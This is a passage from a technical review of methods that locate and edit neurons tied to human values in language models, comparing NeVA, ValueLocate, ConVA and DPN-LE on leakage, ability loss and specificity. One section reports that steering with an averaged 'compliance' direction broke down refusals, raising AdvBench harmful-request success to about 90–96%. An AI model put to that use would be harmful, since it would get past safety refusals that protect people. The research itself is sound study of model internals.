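Only part of ValueLocate's rule can be made permanent exactly by changing the model's weights. The rule multiplies each supporting neuron's activation by a fixed number, $1 + \gamma\delta$, so the neuron's output weights can be multiplied by that number instead. For opposing neurons, the rule depends on the sign of the activation, so no fixed multiplier reproduces it exactly. Setting their output weights to zero is a close approximation if the rule applies to the gate. If it applies to the product,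 doing so would also remove large negative activations, which the original rule keeps.

NeVA's rule cannot be written into a gated layer by scaling a neuron's output weights. At a strength of 0.9, an aligned neuron needs a multiplier of 1.9 when its activation is positive and 0.1 when it is negative, and one output weight vector can't provide both. Making the rule permanent would require changing the layer's activation function as well as its weights. In a ReLU layer, activations are never negative, so NeVA scales each neuron by a constant, which can be written into the weights.

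A fixed multiplier could approximate NeVA for neurons whose activations nearly always have the same sign. For example, an aligned neuron with an overlap of 1 might have an activation of +2 on three quarters of tokens and −2 on the rest. NeVA moves the stream towards the value by 1.8 on every token. A constant multiplier of 1.9 moves it by 1.8 on three quarters of the tokens and by −1.8 on the others, an average of 0.9. If the two signs were equally common, the average would be zero. Before making such an edit permanent, researchers could record how often each neuron's activation is positive on relevant texts.

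The saving in running time would be modest, since Yang and colleagues report that NeVA processes a batch of 50 prompts in about five seconds. ConVA takes up to five seconds for a single prompt and is hard to run in batches because it calculates a separate steering strength for each prompt. Fine-tuning, which also changes the model permanently, took them up to six hours per value on an Nvidia H800 processor. Another permanent option is to copy the weights of selected neurons from a fine-tuned model.

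### Settings to tune again for each model

Value directions or activation differences have to be measured separately for each new model. The settings are the layers to edit, the share of neurons to edit and the strength of the edit, and some of these carry over to a new model better than others.

NeVA's strength setting carried over well between two model families. Yang and colleagues used identical strengths and neuron shares for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on all ten values, and only slightly higher settings for Llama-2-13B. One likely reason is that NeVA changes each activation in proportion to its size. CAA, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction, needed more adjustment. On Llama-3-8B, its multiplier ranged from 0.05 for hedonism to 0.30 for power and self-direction.

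The edited layers differ in number across the three models, but in each one NeVA's range starts about 30% of the way up the network and ends at about 75% to 85%. This range is a reasonable starting point for another model of similar design, and researchers can then refine it using probe accuracy and the fluency of the answers.

A constant multiplier transfers less well between models. Han and colleagues used different multipliers even within one model family, 7 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Multiplying by 7 adds six times as much to a neuron's original contribution as multiplying by 2. Yet scaling the shared neurons by 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and by 2 in Llama-3.1-8B raised English questionnaire scores by similar amounts.

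Han and colleagues chose their steering strength by testing a range of multipliers and keeping the highest one that lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points. The same approach would work for neuron edits if it also limited how much fluency the model could lose.

ValueLocate appears to need the least tuning, since Su and colleagues kept $\gamma$ at 2 for models from 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. But they chose the 3-point cut-off using Llama-3.1-8B, and a different cut-off might suit the other models better.

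Researchers should tune the strength of an edit on different questions from those in the final test. The ConVA data that Yang and colleagues used contain 100 evaluation questions per value and pairs for training probes, but no separate set for choosing the strength. If they chose it using the evaluation questions, the reported success rates are probably somewhat too high. Setting aside some of the questions for tuning would avoid this but would make the final score noisier.

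## Measuring the edit and its side effects

Whether an edit counts as successful depends on how researchers score the model's answers. The value studies use four measures, and each can miss something important.

| Measure | What the model does | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire (Han and colleagues) | Rates its similarity to a described person | Whether it acts on the value |
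| Forced choice (Hu and colleagues) | States its support for each option in a dilemma | Whether it would raise the value unprompted |
| Judge's rating from 1 to 5 (Su and colleagues) | Answers an open question | What the answer finally recommends |
| Control success rate (Jin and colleagues, Yang and colleagues) | Answers an open dilemma | How strongly it favours the value |

Researchers can compare a model's questionnaire answers with people's answers to the same items. Each item in the Portrait Values Questionnaire describes a person, such as a woman who wants to be rich and own expensive things, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person. Su and colleagues object that a model can score such an item without revealing what it would prioritise, though they use a 40-item version as a supplementary test. Because the items describe people who hold a value, an edit that only makes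 the model agree more readily would raise all ten value scores. Subtracting the model's average over all items from each score would remove most of this effect.

Forced-choice questions make the model choose between options, so a general tendency to agree affects the results less. But the options state what is at stake, and a model that picks the right one may still never mention the value when it gives ordinary advice. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), a study of value preferences in answers of different lengths, warns that findings from surveys, psychological tests and moral dilemmas may not carry over to other uses.

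Open answers are closer to ordinary use, but they need a judge. In the ValueLocate tests, the judge model follows G-EVAL, a procedure in which it reasons step by step and then fills in a form with a score. Averaging ten runs per answer reduces random variation in the scores but not bias. The score reflects how relevant an answer is to a value, which can differ from how much the answer favours that value. Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to travel. One answer praises stability, safety and a secure income at length, then recommends going. Another says only "Stay until you have a new contract." The first says more about security, but only the second recommends the more secure choice. A judge that looks for relevance could easily make the mistake of ranking the first higher on security.

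Edits may well produce this kind of text. When Yang and colleagues converted their direction for conformity into words, the top results included "conformity", "compliance" and "adherence". Pushing the residual stream along such a direction can make these words more likely regardless of what the model recommends. Researchers could check for this by reducing each answer to its recommended action before the judge sees it.

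Value words alone are less likely to raise the control success rate, because it depends on which option the answer prioritises. Jin and colleagues, who introduced it, report strong agreement between human and GPT-4 judgements. However, a firm "yes" may be enough to count as a success, since "yes" favours the target value in all five example questions in the two papers. The hedonism question, for example, is whether Ava should attend a celebrity chef's class rather than a community workshop. Since balanced answers count as failures, an edit that only made the model more agreeable and less cautious would raise the rate for every value. Asking half of the questions the other way round (should Ava go to the workshop instead?) would distinguish hedonism from a tendency to say "yes".

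The judge's instructions can also cause errors. Yang and colleagues print an example in which the target value is achievement, but the last instruction also mentions "a strong preference for security". This phrase, probably left over from another version of the prompt, makes it unclear which label an answer that shows this preference should get.

### Are a model's values stable enough to measure?

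A change in score after an edit is hard to interpret if the unedited model's answers already vary between runs. *Do LLMs Have Values?* found such variation in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Even with little sampling randomness, over half of the tested questions on one subjective task, predicting the emoji that goes with a tweet, got inconsistent answers across five runs. That task reveals little about values. More relevant is the paper's main experiment, which put 150,000 queries to each model and mapped the answers onto Schwartz's ten values. Each model's answers varied around a fairly stable centre, and 11 of 21 representative models varied less than the population of any country in the comparison. The paper therefore treats a model's values as a distribution rather than a single point.

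*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across eight recent models, a model's answers disagreed with each other 13% of the time on average and with other models' answers 22% of the time. The rate of self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. An edit should therefore change the answers clearly more than rerunning the unedited model does.

Wording is another source of variation. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that an answer should stay the same when a question changes in form but not in meaning. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording affected self-reported values moderately but had little effect on decision tasks. Each scenario in these tasks offers four actions that correspond to four values, and one of those values is the designated target. Stable performance may therefore partly show that the model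 understands the target value, rather than that it prefers it.

A perfectly repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), each model completed a Q-sort ten times, sorting statements into an order. Qwen3-8B's results had a correlation of 1.000 across runs, compared with 0.473 for GPT-5.1 at the lowest temperature. But the study found that a model's answers can be highly stable without matching the structure of human values. Repeating a questionnaire after an edit tests whether the change is reliable, but showing that the change concerns values requires another kind of measure.

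### Value leakage

Yang and colleagues use the term "value leakage" for a rise in other values when an edit targets one. Let $S_j^{(i)}$ be the control success rate for value $j$ after an edit for value $i$, and $S_j^{(0)}$ the rate in the unedited model. The leakage into value $j$ is

$$L_{j,i} = \max\bigl(S_j^{(i)} - S_j^{(0)},\, 0\bigr)$$

Some values are harder to raise than others, so they divide the leakage by the gain that an edit for value $j$ itself achieves. This gives the normalised leakage ratio:

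$$\text{NLR}_{j,i} = \frac{L_{j,i}}{G_j}, \qquad G_j = S_j^{(j)} - S_j^{(0)}$$

A small positive minimum for $G_j$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the unedited model favours power in 10% of its answers. An edit for achievement raises this to 25%, and an edit for power raises it to 40%. The leakage is 15 percentage points and the gain is 30, so the ratio is 0.5, meaning the achievement edit raises power half as much as the power edit does.

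The paper's printed formula divides by the gain of the edited value, while its text describes dividing by the gain of the evaluated value, as above. The choice affects the result. If the achievement edit raised achievement by 46 points, the printed formula would give 15/46, or 0.33.

On Llama-3-8B, the ratio averaged over all 90 pairs of different values was 0.402 with NeVA, about 40% lower than the 0.673 with ConVA. With ConVA, many pairs had a ratio of 1 or more, meaning the unintended rise in a value was at least as large as the gain from editing that value directly.

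However, a lower ratio can still mean more total leakage if the gain is larger. Yang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparably strong on the target value, but for achievement NeVA gained 46 points and ConVA only 22. A ratio of 0.402 with NeVA would correspond to about 18 points of leakage into achievement, while 0.673 with ConVA would correspond to about 15. NeVA seems to leak less for a given gain, but it may not leak less in total. A fairer test would adjust both methods to produce the same gain, then compare their leakage in points.

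The formula also counts some random variation as leakage because it includes rises and ignores falls. Suppose an edit has no effect on a value that the model favours in 30% of its answers. With 100 questions and independent variation before and after the edit, the measured leakage would still average about 2.6 points. Using the same questions both times should reduce this error.

Yang and colleagues add up the leakage within and between Schwartz's four higher-order dimensions and convert the totals to shares. Most of NeVA's leakage stays within the edited value's dimension, while ConVA's spreads broadly across all four. If leakage were equal for every pair of values, only 11% of the leakage into a two-value dimension would come from edits within that dimension, or 22% for a three-value dimension. NeVA's leakage is therefore much more concentrated than that, though shares don't show how large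 the leakage is.

Schwartz's theory predicts some of this pattern, because neighbouring values such as benevolence and universalism should rise together. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering directions follow Schwartz's circle of values. The team placed 20 finer values 18 degrees apart and used the cosine of the angle between two values as the predicted similarity of their directions. This gives 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites. In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, the rank correlation between predicted and measured similarity was 0.46 for CAA and 0.51 for the best method. In the instruction-tuned version, CAA's correlation was only 0.24.

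Abootorabi and colleagues also found that methods whose directions matched the circle more closely had more predictable side effects, raising compatible values and lowering opposing ones. A rise in a neighbouring value can therefore mean an edit is working properly, while a joint rise in security and stimulation, which are opposing values, is harder to justify. The normalised leakage ratio treats both rises alike and gives no credit for lowering an opposing value. Comparing each change with the circle's prediction would be more informative, but the weak correlation after instruction tuning suggests the theory accounts for only part of the leakage in the kind of model NeVA edits.

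### What the edit costs in ability and fluency

Yang and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over edits for the ten values.

| Model | Unedited | NeVA | ConVA | CAA | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.7 | 64.1 | 64.1 | 65.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 49.2 | 49.1 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 47.2 |
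| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.6 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 |

NeVA lost at most 1.6 points and did better than fine-tuning on all three models. Its advantage over steering was less consistent. On Llama-3-8B, it scored the same as ConVA and slightly below CAA. On Qwen2.5-7B, NeVA lost no points, while CAA lost almost 7. The average over ten values could hide a large loss for one of them.

Earlier results for ConVA show how much these side effects can vary. Jin and colleagues designed it with a gate, a separate classifier that switches steering off when a prompt is unrelated to values. On four MMLU subjects, Llama-2-7B scored 47.6% unedited, 45.5% with ConVA and 27.2% with ConVA but no gate, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Yang and colleagues also removed the gate but measured a loss of only 1.6 points on Llama-3-8B. The experiments used different models and questions, and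 possibly different steering strengths, so a small loss in one set-up doesn't guarantee a small loss in another.

Yang and colleagues found little loss of fluency on their measure. On Llama-3-8B, the judge rated more than 97% of NeVA's answers grammatical for every value. But they instructed the judge to ignore logic and completeness, so an irrelevant answer can pass. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) measured relevance and coherence directly. Steering scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, while two prompting methods scored 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance and about 88 for coherence. These results are for steering rather than neuron editing, but they show why a test of grammar isn't enough to judge the quality of answers.

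There is less evidence about the side effects of ValueLocate. Su and colleagues scored text quality only when they chose the cut-off for selecting neurons. They acknowledge as a limitation that they did not evaluate the edited models' fluency, coherence or reasoning.

### How many neurons does an edit need?

Two methods from personality research offer a useful comparison because they edit very different numbers of neurons in the same model, Llama-3-8B. The first, NPTI, which Deng and colleagues developed before ValueLocate, raises the activations of neurons that support a trait and suppresses neurons that support its opposite. The size of the increase depends on each neuron's usual peak activation and on the difference in how often it activates for the two poles of the trait.

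Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) present the second method in *DPN-LE*. They run the model on 1,000 pairs of prompts per trait, with one prompt in each pair for each pole of the trait, and calculate the difference $s_k$ in each neuron's average activation. They select a neuron if Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the neuron's typical spread, is more than 0.8 and the size of the difference is in the top 0.5%. To strengthen a trait, they add $\gamma s_k$ to the activation of each selected neuron, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the edit.

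The added amount is the same for every token. In a Llama model, the edit therefore adds a fixed vector to the layer's output:

$$\Delta F = \gamma \sum_k s_k\, o_k$$

This makes DPN-LE equivalent to steering with a direction built from the output weight vectors of the selected neurons.

The table compares the two methods, using figures reported by Zheng and colleagues. Each trait or fluency score is the sum of two ratings from 1 to 5, one for each pole. The last two rows give the percentage-point change in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

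| Measure (average over five traits) | NPTI | DPN-LE |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per pole | About 21,700 | About 710 |
| Trait score | 9.43 | 9.11 |
| Fluency | 9.86 | 9.08 |
| GSM8K after raising a trait | −16.0 | −10.3 |
| GSM8K after lowering a trait | −40.8 | −5.1 |

An unedited model starts at about 6 on the trait scale, not zero (Qwen2.5-7B scores 5.99), because a low rating for one pole goes with a high rating for the other. Measured from 6, DPN-LE's gain is about 90% of NPTI's, with about 3% as many neurons.

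The figures for mathematics are less convincing. Zheng and colleagues tuned the strength for each pole, between 0.8 and 1.5, to get the best trait scores. But they measured mathematics performance at a strength of 0.8 throughout, which gives an average trait score of only 8.02. The drop in mathematics performance at a trait score of 9.11 is therefore unknown, and probably larger than the drop shown in the table.

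The two groups also disagree about NPTI. Deng and colleagues found that GSM8K accuracy fell by at most 4.1 points and rose slightly when they increased conscientiousness. Zheng and colleagues found losses of 5 to 66 points with the same model and strength setting. The unedited model scored similarly in both studies, at 77.9% and 75.4%, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the prompts or how each group extracted the final answer. If Deng and colleagues' figures are right, NPTI harms mathematics less than DPN-LE does, despite editing 30 times as many neurons. The claim that editing fewer neurons protects ability therefore depends on which figures are right.

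Some loss of ability may come from the trait itself. When Deng and colleagues made the model more neurotic, its accuracy on common-sense questions fell by 7 points. Its explanations became anxious and unsure, which affected its answers. Editing a value could similarly lower accuracy without damaging neurons that the model needs for reasoning.

Better evidence about the number of neurons comes from a test within DPN-LE. Zheng and colleagues kept the strength at 1.0 and varied the share of neurons selected in each edited layer:

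| Share of neurons | Trait score | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.55 | 9.90 |
| 0.5% | 8.59 | 9.33 |
| 1% | 8.60 | 8.46 |
| 2% | 8.63 | 8.13 |
| 3% | 8.68 | 7.78 |

With DPN-LE, selecting more than 0.5% of neurons adds almost nothing to the trait score but clearly reduces fluency. In contrast, NeVA's success rate for achievement kept rising up to 4% of neurons. This may be because DPN-LE selects the neurons with the largest activation differences first, while NeVA ignores activation when it ranks neurons.

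Editing a small set of neurons can be enough to change a trait even if the trait affects many more. In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, 29% of neurons passed the Cohen's $d$ test on average across the five traits. The test for the size of the difference excludes most of these, so the small size of the set largely reflects where the researchers set that cut-off.

This comparison also depends on the measure. Researchers used a 300-item personality questionnaire to test how closely each method could reproduce the profiles of real people. NPTI's total error was 3.50 and DPN-LE's was 6.75, a much wider gap than in the judged answers. NPTI had an advantage because it used people's scores on a shorter version of the questionnaire to guide its edits.

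### Long conversations and several values at once

Yang and colleagues tested single replies and edited one value at a time. Longer conversations could give different results. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), answers become less stable as a session grows, and a model may end up contradicting what it said earlier. An edit that acts on every token might prevent this drift, but it might also worsen the drift because the model reads its own one-sided answers as part of the conversation. Researchers could test this by posing the same dilemma at the start of a conversation and again after 10 and 50 turns, with and without the edit.

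Evidence on editing several traits or values at once is mostly anecdotal. When Deng and colleagues activated neurons for extraversion and neuroticism together, the model's answer expressed both excitement and worry about approaching an influential person at a party. They present such answers as individual cases, without scores. Jin and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that it may be difficult to give each value a specific weight with existing methods for controlling several concepts.

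Research in 2026 has begun to test combinations of values. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) set targets for two or five values at once, each with an intensity from −2 to +2. Some values fell even when their own target was positive. For instance, conformity could fall when universalism had a target of +2. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) adds steering vectors for several Schwartz values together, and *VIAS* (2026) studies steering for overlapping organisational values. Both steer with whole directions rather than editing selected neurons.

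Neuron editing is also difficult because one neuron can support one value and oppose another. Suppose a researcher uses NeVA at a strength of 0.9 to raise both security and stimulation, and a neuron with a positive activation supports security but opposes stimulation. The security edit multiplies the neuron's activation by 1.9, and the stimulation edit multiplies it by 0.1. Applying one edit after the other leaves 19% of the original activation, while adding the two changes leaves it unchanged. Yang and colleagues warn that simply combining neuron edits may have unstable effects, but they do not propose a rule for such conflicts.

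## Whether the located neurons are specific to values

An edit can raise a value score by changing something more general than the value. If doubling certain activations makes a model's advice more cautious, the neurons may be linked to the value of security. They may also be linked to words about danger, approval of any kind, a readiness to follow instructions, or a firm tone. Each explanation predicts different side effects on text that doesn't involve the value.

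| What the neurons might carry | What the edit would also change |
|---|---|
| Wording typical of the value | Word choice in texts that recommend nothing |
| Normative judgment by any standard | Verdicts on manners, prudence or workmanship |
| Instruction-following | Compliance with requests unrelated to values |
| Tone | Bluntness or warmth in answers to factual questions |

Several explanations can be true at once, since a set of several thousand neurons may contain some of every kind.

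### What random neurons can rule out

Editing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect in both ValueLocate and NeVA. Yang and colleagues conclude from their control that the selected neurons "play a functional role in value expression". This conclusion is stronger than the control supports, because the random neurons matched the selected ones only in number.

Both methods strengthen a neuron by multiplying its activation, so the size of the change depends on how active the neuron already was. Suppose the selected neurons have an average activation of 2 and the random ones 0.2. Multiplying by 1.9 adds an average of 1.8 to the selected neurons and 0.18 to the random ones. The random edit may fail to change the answers only because it is ten times smaller.

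A better control pairs each selected neuron with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation, a similar activation frequency and an equally long output weight vector. Frequency matters because a neuron with an activation of 4 on 5% of tokens has the same average as one with an activation of 0.2 on every token, but editing the first changes a few tokens strongly, and one of them may decide the answer. Matching frequency is most important for ValueLocate, because a neuron that is nearly always or nearly never active cannot reach its 3-point cut-off. NeVA ignores activations when it selects neurons, so its random set may already have fairly similar frequencies.

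A matched control using random neurons would show that the effect isn't just what any disturbance of that size produces. It would leave all four explanations in the table open, because random neurons rarely encode values, approval or tone. The other baselines in the ValueLocate experiments are more informative. Methods designed for facts and tasks produced most of the same effect, which is hard to explain if the effect depends on neurons specific to values. Separating a value from approval in general requires comparison texts that call for approval for reasons unrelated to that value.

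### Moral judgment and other kinds of judgment

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, wrote such texts for morality. They tested 14 models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which the value studies also used.

The material consists of pairs of short phrases that differ in one to three tokens, with one version better than the other:

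- **80 moral pairs**, such as comforting or mocking a crying child at the playground.
- **107 normative pairs**, which involve a standard other than morality: prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or the quality of evidence. One example is inspecting or forgetting the tent before the first camping trip.
- **40 descriptive pairs**, in which nobody's conduct is at issue, such as the harvest after a season of steady rain or severe drought.

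Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 candidate pairs, and Liga and colleagues dropped 15 based on their ratings. Among the remaining pairs, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 on a moral rating scale from 0 to 3, and the normative pairs averaged 0.2.

Each prompt gives the model two example sentences, one about something good and one about something bad, followed by "[phrase] is" for it to continue. The score is the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The score for the better version of the phrase minus the score for the worse one measures the model's preference. A second set of prompts ends in "is morally".

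To find neurons that distinguish morality from other standards, Liga and colleagues recorded each neuron's activation (the product, not the gate alone) at the last token. With "morally" in the prompt, moral pairs changed the models' internal activity 13% to 91% more than normative pairs did. On raw changes, any neuron involved in judging would therefore look moral. They corrected for this by dividing each neuron's change by the total change in its layer, then proceeded as follows:

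1. On half of the pairs, select the 25 neurons in each layer whose share of the change differs most between moral and normative pairs. This gives 200 to 900 neurons per model, or 0.1% to 0.2% of the total.
2. On the other half, replace each selected neuron's activation at the last token with its mean.
3. Measure how much the model's preference changes, and subtract the average change from ten random sets with similar activity.
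4. Swap the halves and repeat.

An effect counted as specific to morality if the preference fell on moral pairs and fell significantly more there than on normative pairs. This happened in four of the 14 models, all Llama models, without the word "morally", and in one model with it. The table shows those four models and three others. Each cell gives the percentage change in preference on moral pairs, then on normative pairs.

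| Model | Without "morally" | With "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −9 / −1 | +1 / −2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −8 / −2 | 0 / −3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5 / 0 | −2 / −4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −9 / +1 | −3 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −7 / −8 | −4 / −6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +12 / +3 | −1 / −6 |
| Gemma-2B | +13 / +1 | 0 / −3 |

In the models in the last two rows, the same procedure strengthened the moral preference by more than it weakened it in any Llama model. This is a reason for caution about the first four rows. Neurons that respond differently to moral pairs evidently affect moral verdicts in some models, but the direction of the effect varies between models.

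The shared part is much larger. For each neuron, Liga and colleagues calculated the average change in activation from the better version of a pair to the worse one. Across late-layer neurons, the changes on moral pairs correlated with the changes on normative pairs at 0.70 to 0.94 in every model. The correlation with descriptive pairs was 0.45 to 0.88. A neuron that becomes more active when comforting turns into mocking therefore tends to do the same when a careful act turns into a careless one.

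These shared neurons also affect verdicts. The researchers selected the 25 neurons per layer that changed most consistently on normative pairs, without using any moral pairs. When the prompt included "morally", replacing these neurons weakened both moral and normative preferences in 10 of the 14 models. Without the word, replacing them weakened the moral preference by 13% in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 9% for neurons selected for responding differently to morality, but strengthened it in the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B models.

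Even the small specific effect may reflect the topic more than morality. To test this, Liga and colleagues wrote 23 "twins", each with one pair about harm to others and a second pair about the same harm to oneself. An example is driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or your own. Replacing the supposedly moral neurons weakened both verdicts about equally. Only the two Llama-3.1-8B models showed a larger effect when the harm was to others, by one or two percentage points. The models represent the difference, since a classifier trained on the residual stream identified the moral twin 90% of the time. They seem to encode whether a matter is moral but compute the verdict mostly with neurons they also use for other judgments.

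Results for other parts of the network agree. The ten attention heads with the largest apparent link to morality in each model accounted for the same share of the effect for moral and normative pairs. Steering with a direction computed only from normative pairs shifted moral verdicts in all 14 models.

The study also contains a clear case of a wording cue. Liga and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a residual stream vector down into a few components, called features, from a large learned set. The features that had separated moral from neutral prompts turned out to follow the word "morally". When a phrase about the harvest ended in that word, they were 70% to 99% as active as for a moral phrase, and without it they were nearly inactive. Matching the random controls on activity also didn't guarantee an equally large disturbance, since in several cases removing the selected features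 took out a vector 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as removing the controls did.

### How far this applies to Schwartz's values

Some of ValueLocate's contrasts compare a pleasant person with an unpleasant one, much like moral pairs, so its test could select neurons that respond to approval in general. NeVA is less likely to have this problem because its training texts justify both characters' behaviour. General approval also can't explain why an edit would favour security over stimulation when both options are attractive. But the leakage results show that an edit for one value often raises others too, as would happen if the values partly shared neurons.

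The experiments also give the models different tasks. Liga and colleagues measured one word after a short phrase, without a chat format, while the value studies judge whole answers. When Liga and colleagues instead asked the models to choose between two options, with no evaluative words in the prompt or the answer, removing the ten attention heads weakened the moral preference more than removing any random set did in only 6 of 14 models. A shared mechanism for words such as "good" and "wrong" may therefore matter less in ordinary advice.

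The same design could test value neurons directly. The two items in each pair would differ in security in the first set, in another value in the second, and in etiquette in the third. The difference in approval would be the same in all three sets. An edit specific to security should change the model's preference only on the first set.

### Compliance and vocabulary

Han and colleagues also tested whether their prompted directions contain the same tendency to comply for every value. For each of the ten values, they subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The resulting vectors had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.476, higher than would be expected if prompting added something different for each value.

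The researchers then averaged these vectors, which covered values as different as power and benevolence. They steered models with the average while presenting harmful requests and system prompts that urged the model to comply. This weakened the models' refusals. On the AdvBench benchmark, the success rate of the harmful requests over nine system prompts rose from 13.3% to 96.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27.0% to 89.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

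"Instruction-following" may be too broad a name for this. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as including a keyword or using a certain format, the same steering cut Llama-3.1-8B's success rate from 30% to 15% and raised Qwen2.5-7B's by only two points. Both models improved by 5 or 6 points at translating a sentence with a requested grammatical gender. These results look more like a loss of resistance than a general gain in following instructions.

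Neurons located from prompted responses are the most likely to reflect a general tendency to follow instructions rather than a specific value. ValueLocate's contrast should cancel most of this tendency, and NeVA's training texts contain no instructions, but edits with either method could still make a model more compliant. Measuring refusals before and after an edit for each value would test this.

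One effect of prompting is a narrower vocabulary. Han and colleagues took the part of the intrinsic direction that is perpendicular to the prompted direction, and vice versa, and steered Qwen2.5-7B with each of these remainders. With the intrinsic remainder, 40% of the two-word sequences in the answers were distinct, compared with 20% for the prompted remainder. For achievement, frequent words under the prompted remainder included "achieve", "excellence" and "goal", while those under the intrinsic remainder included neutral words such as "provide" and "consider". A judge that looks for value-related language would probably favour the answers produced with the prompted remainder.

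Evidence from a model's actions is harder to explain by vocabulary, because the model can choose an action without using any value words. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, and steering it towards benevolence reduced both. However, people also approve of benevolence more than power, so steering would have the same effect if the neurons encoded only a general difference between good and bad. Steering towards two equally respectable values, such as security and self-direction, would be a stricter test.

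### Automated descriptions of neurons

Another way to examine specificity is to look at which ordinary text activates a neuron. Han and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of 64 tokens from a web corpus through each model. For every neuron, they kept the ten excerpts with the highest activation and had GPT-4o-mini summarise what these had in common. They then read the summaries for the highest-ranked neurons for each value.

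In Qwen2.5-7B, most of the neuron descriptions made sense. A shared neuron for tradition responded to religious practices, rituals and cultural heritage, and one for universalism responded to societal ideals and collective welfare. A smaller number of highly ranked neurons responded to seemingly random contexts.

A neuron's description can match a value and still support a rival explanation. The prompted-unique neurons for tradition respond to words such as "heritage" and "legacy", which suggests that they track wording. One intrinsic-unique neuron for hedonism responds to food and group leisure, and one for tradition responds to community events and festivals, so both may be tracking topics rather than values. The example for both conformity and power is the same neuron, which responds to social approval, criticism and sanctions. This is close to the general judgment of conduct that Liga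 and colleagues found.

The ten excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly are only 0.02% of the sample, so they don't show what it usually responds to. They also don't show what a gated neuron does through negative activations.

For these reasons, a description that doesn't match the value is ambiguous too. Suppose the method describes a value neuron in Llama-3.1-8B as responding to common function words, such as "the" or "is". The neuron may have no connection with the value, and ranking by output weights may have selected it only because its output happens to point in the value's direction. But a model can also gather information about the preceding text at short words. In the prompts without "morally", Liga and colleagues measured the neurons at the word "is", and replacing activations there changed the verdict. So a neuron that activates most on an uninformative word might still carry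 a judgment about the whole phrase.

Researchers could help separate these possibilities by comparing the neuron's activation on the same function word in texts that do and don't express the value. They could also describe excerpts from the whole range of activations, including negative ones. A difference between two models is evidence about their neurons only if it remains after such changes to the method of description.

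The descriptions also need a control. Someone who knows that a neuron ranks high for security may see a link in almost any description that mentions danger or rules. In a blind test, a judge would try to match each description to a value, with descriptions of value neurons and random neurons mixed together.

### Neurons with several unrelated roles

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) showed that small networks can represent more properties than they have neurons, especially when each property is rare. Suppose two neurons have to represent three properties. Security gives activations of (1, 0), cooking (0, 1) and program code (1, 1). The network can tell the three apart as long as they seldom occur together, but neuron 1 is active for both security and code.

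Doubling neuron 1 on a text about security gives (2, 0), a stronger signal for security, as intended. Doubling it on program code gives (2, 1), which looks like code plus security, so the edit interferes with the signal for code.

Contrasting a value with its reversal doesn't exclude neurons that also respond to things other than values. For example, a neuron that responds to both security and code looks specific to security if none of the texts contains code. The entropy score in ValueExploration has the same problem, because it compares twelve values only with each other. Recording activations on a broad sample of ordinary text would reveal these other roles.

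A set of neurons can still be more specific to values than its individual members, because their unrelated second roles partly cancel, like the sideways pushes in a NeVA edit. A second role that the whole set shares does not cancel, and many value neurons might share one, such as approval or tone.

### Two older objections from research on facts

Studies of factual knowledge raised similar doubts before anyone looked for value neurons. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) examined causal tracing, a method that adds noise to the subject of a prompt, restores the original internal vectors at one place at a time, and records where this brings back the correct answer. They then edited the same facts at different layers and found that the strength of the tracing effect at a layer barely predicted whether an edit there would succeed.

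Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) offered a partial explanation in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* They showed that an intervention can work by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use, so an edit can succeed in a place the model doesn't rely on for that fact. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, found that location can still affect how well an edit lasts. Edits confined to components involved in looking up facts held up better across question formats and against attempts to retrain the old answer.

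The same caution applies to value neurons. The follow-up work suggests comparing methods for locating them by how well their edits hold up under new question formats and further training, as well as by the immediate change in score.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) raised the second objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They applied Dai and colleagues' procedure to grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the following noun, and found that it also located neurons they could edit. They also found that edits to facts often failed to carry over to synonyms or to the same relation stated in reverse. In their view, the neurons store patterns in how words occur together, which they don't consider knowledge.

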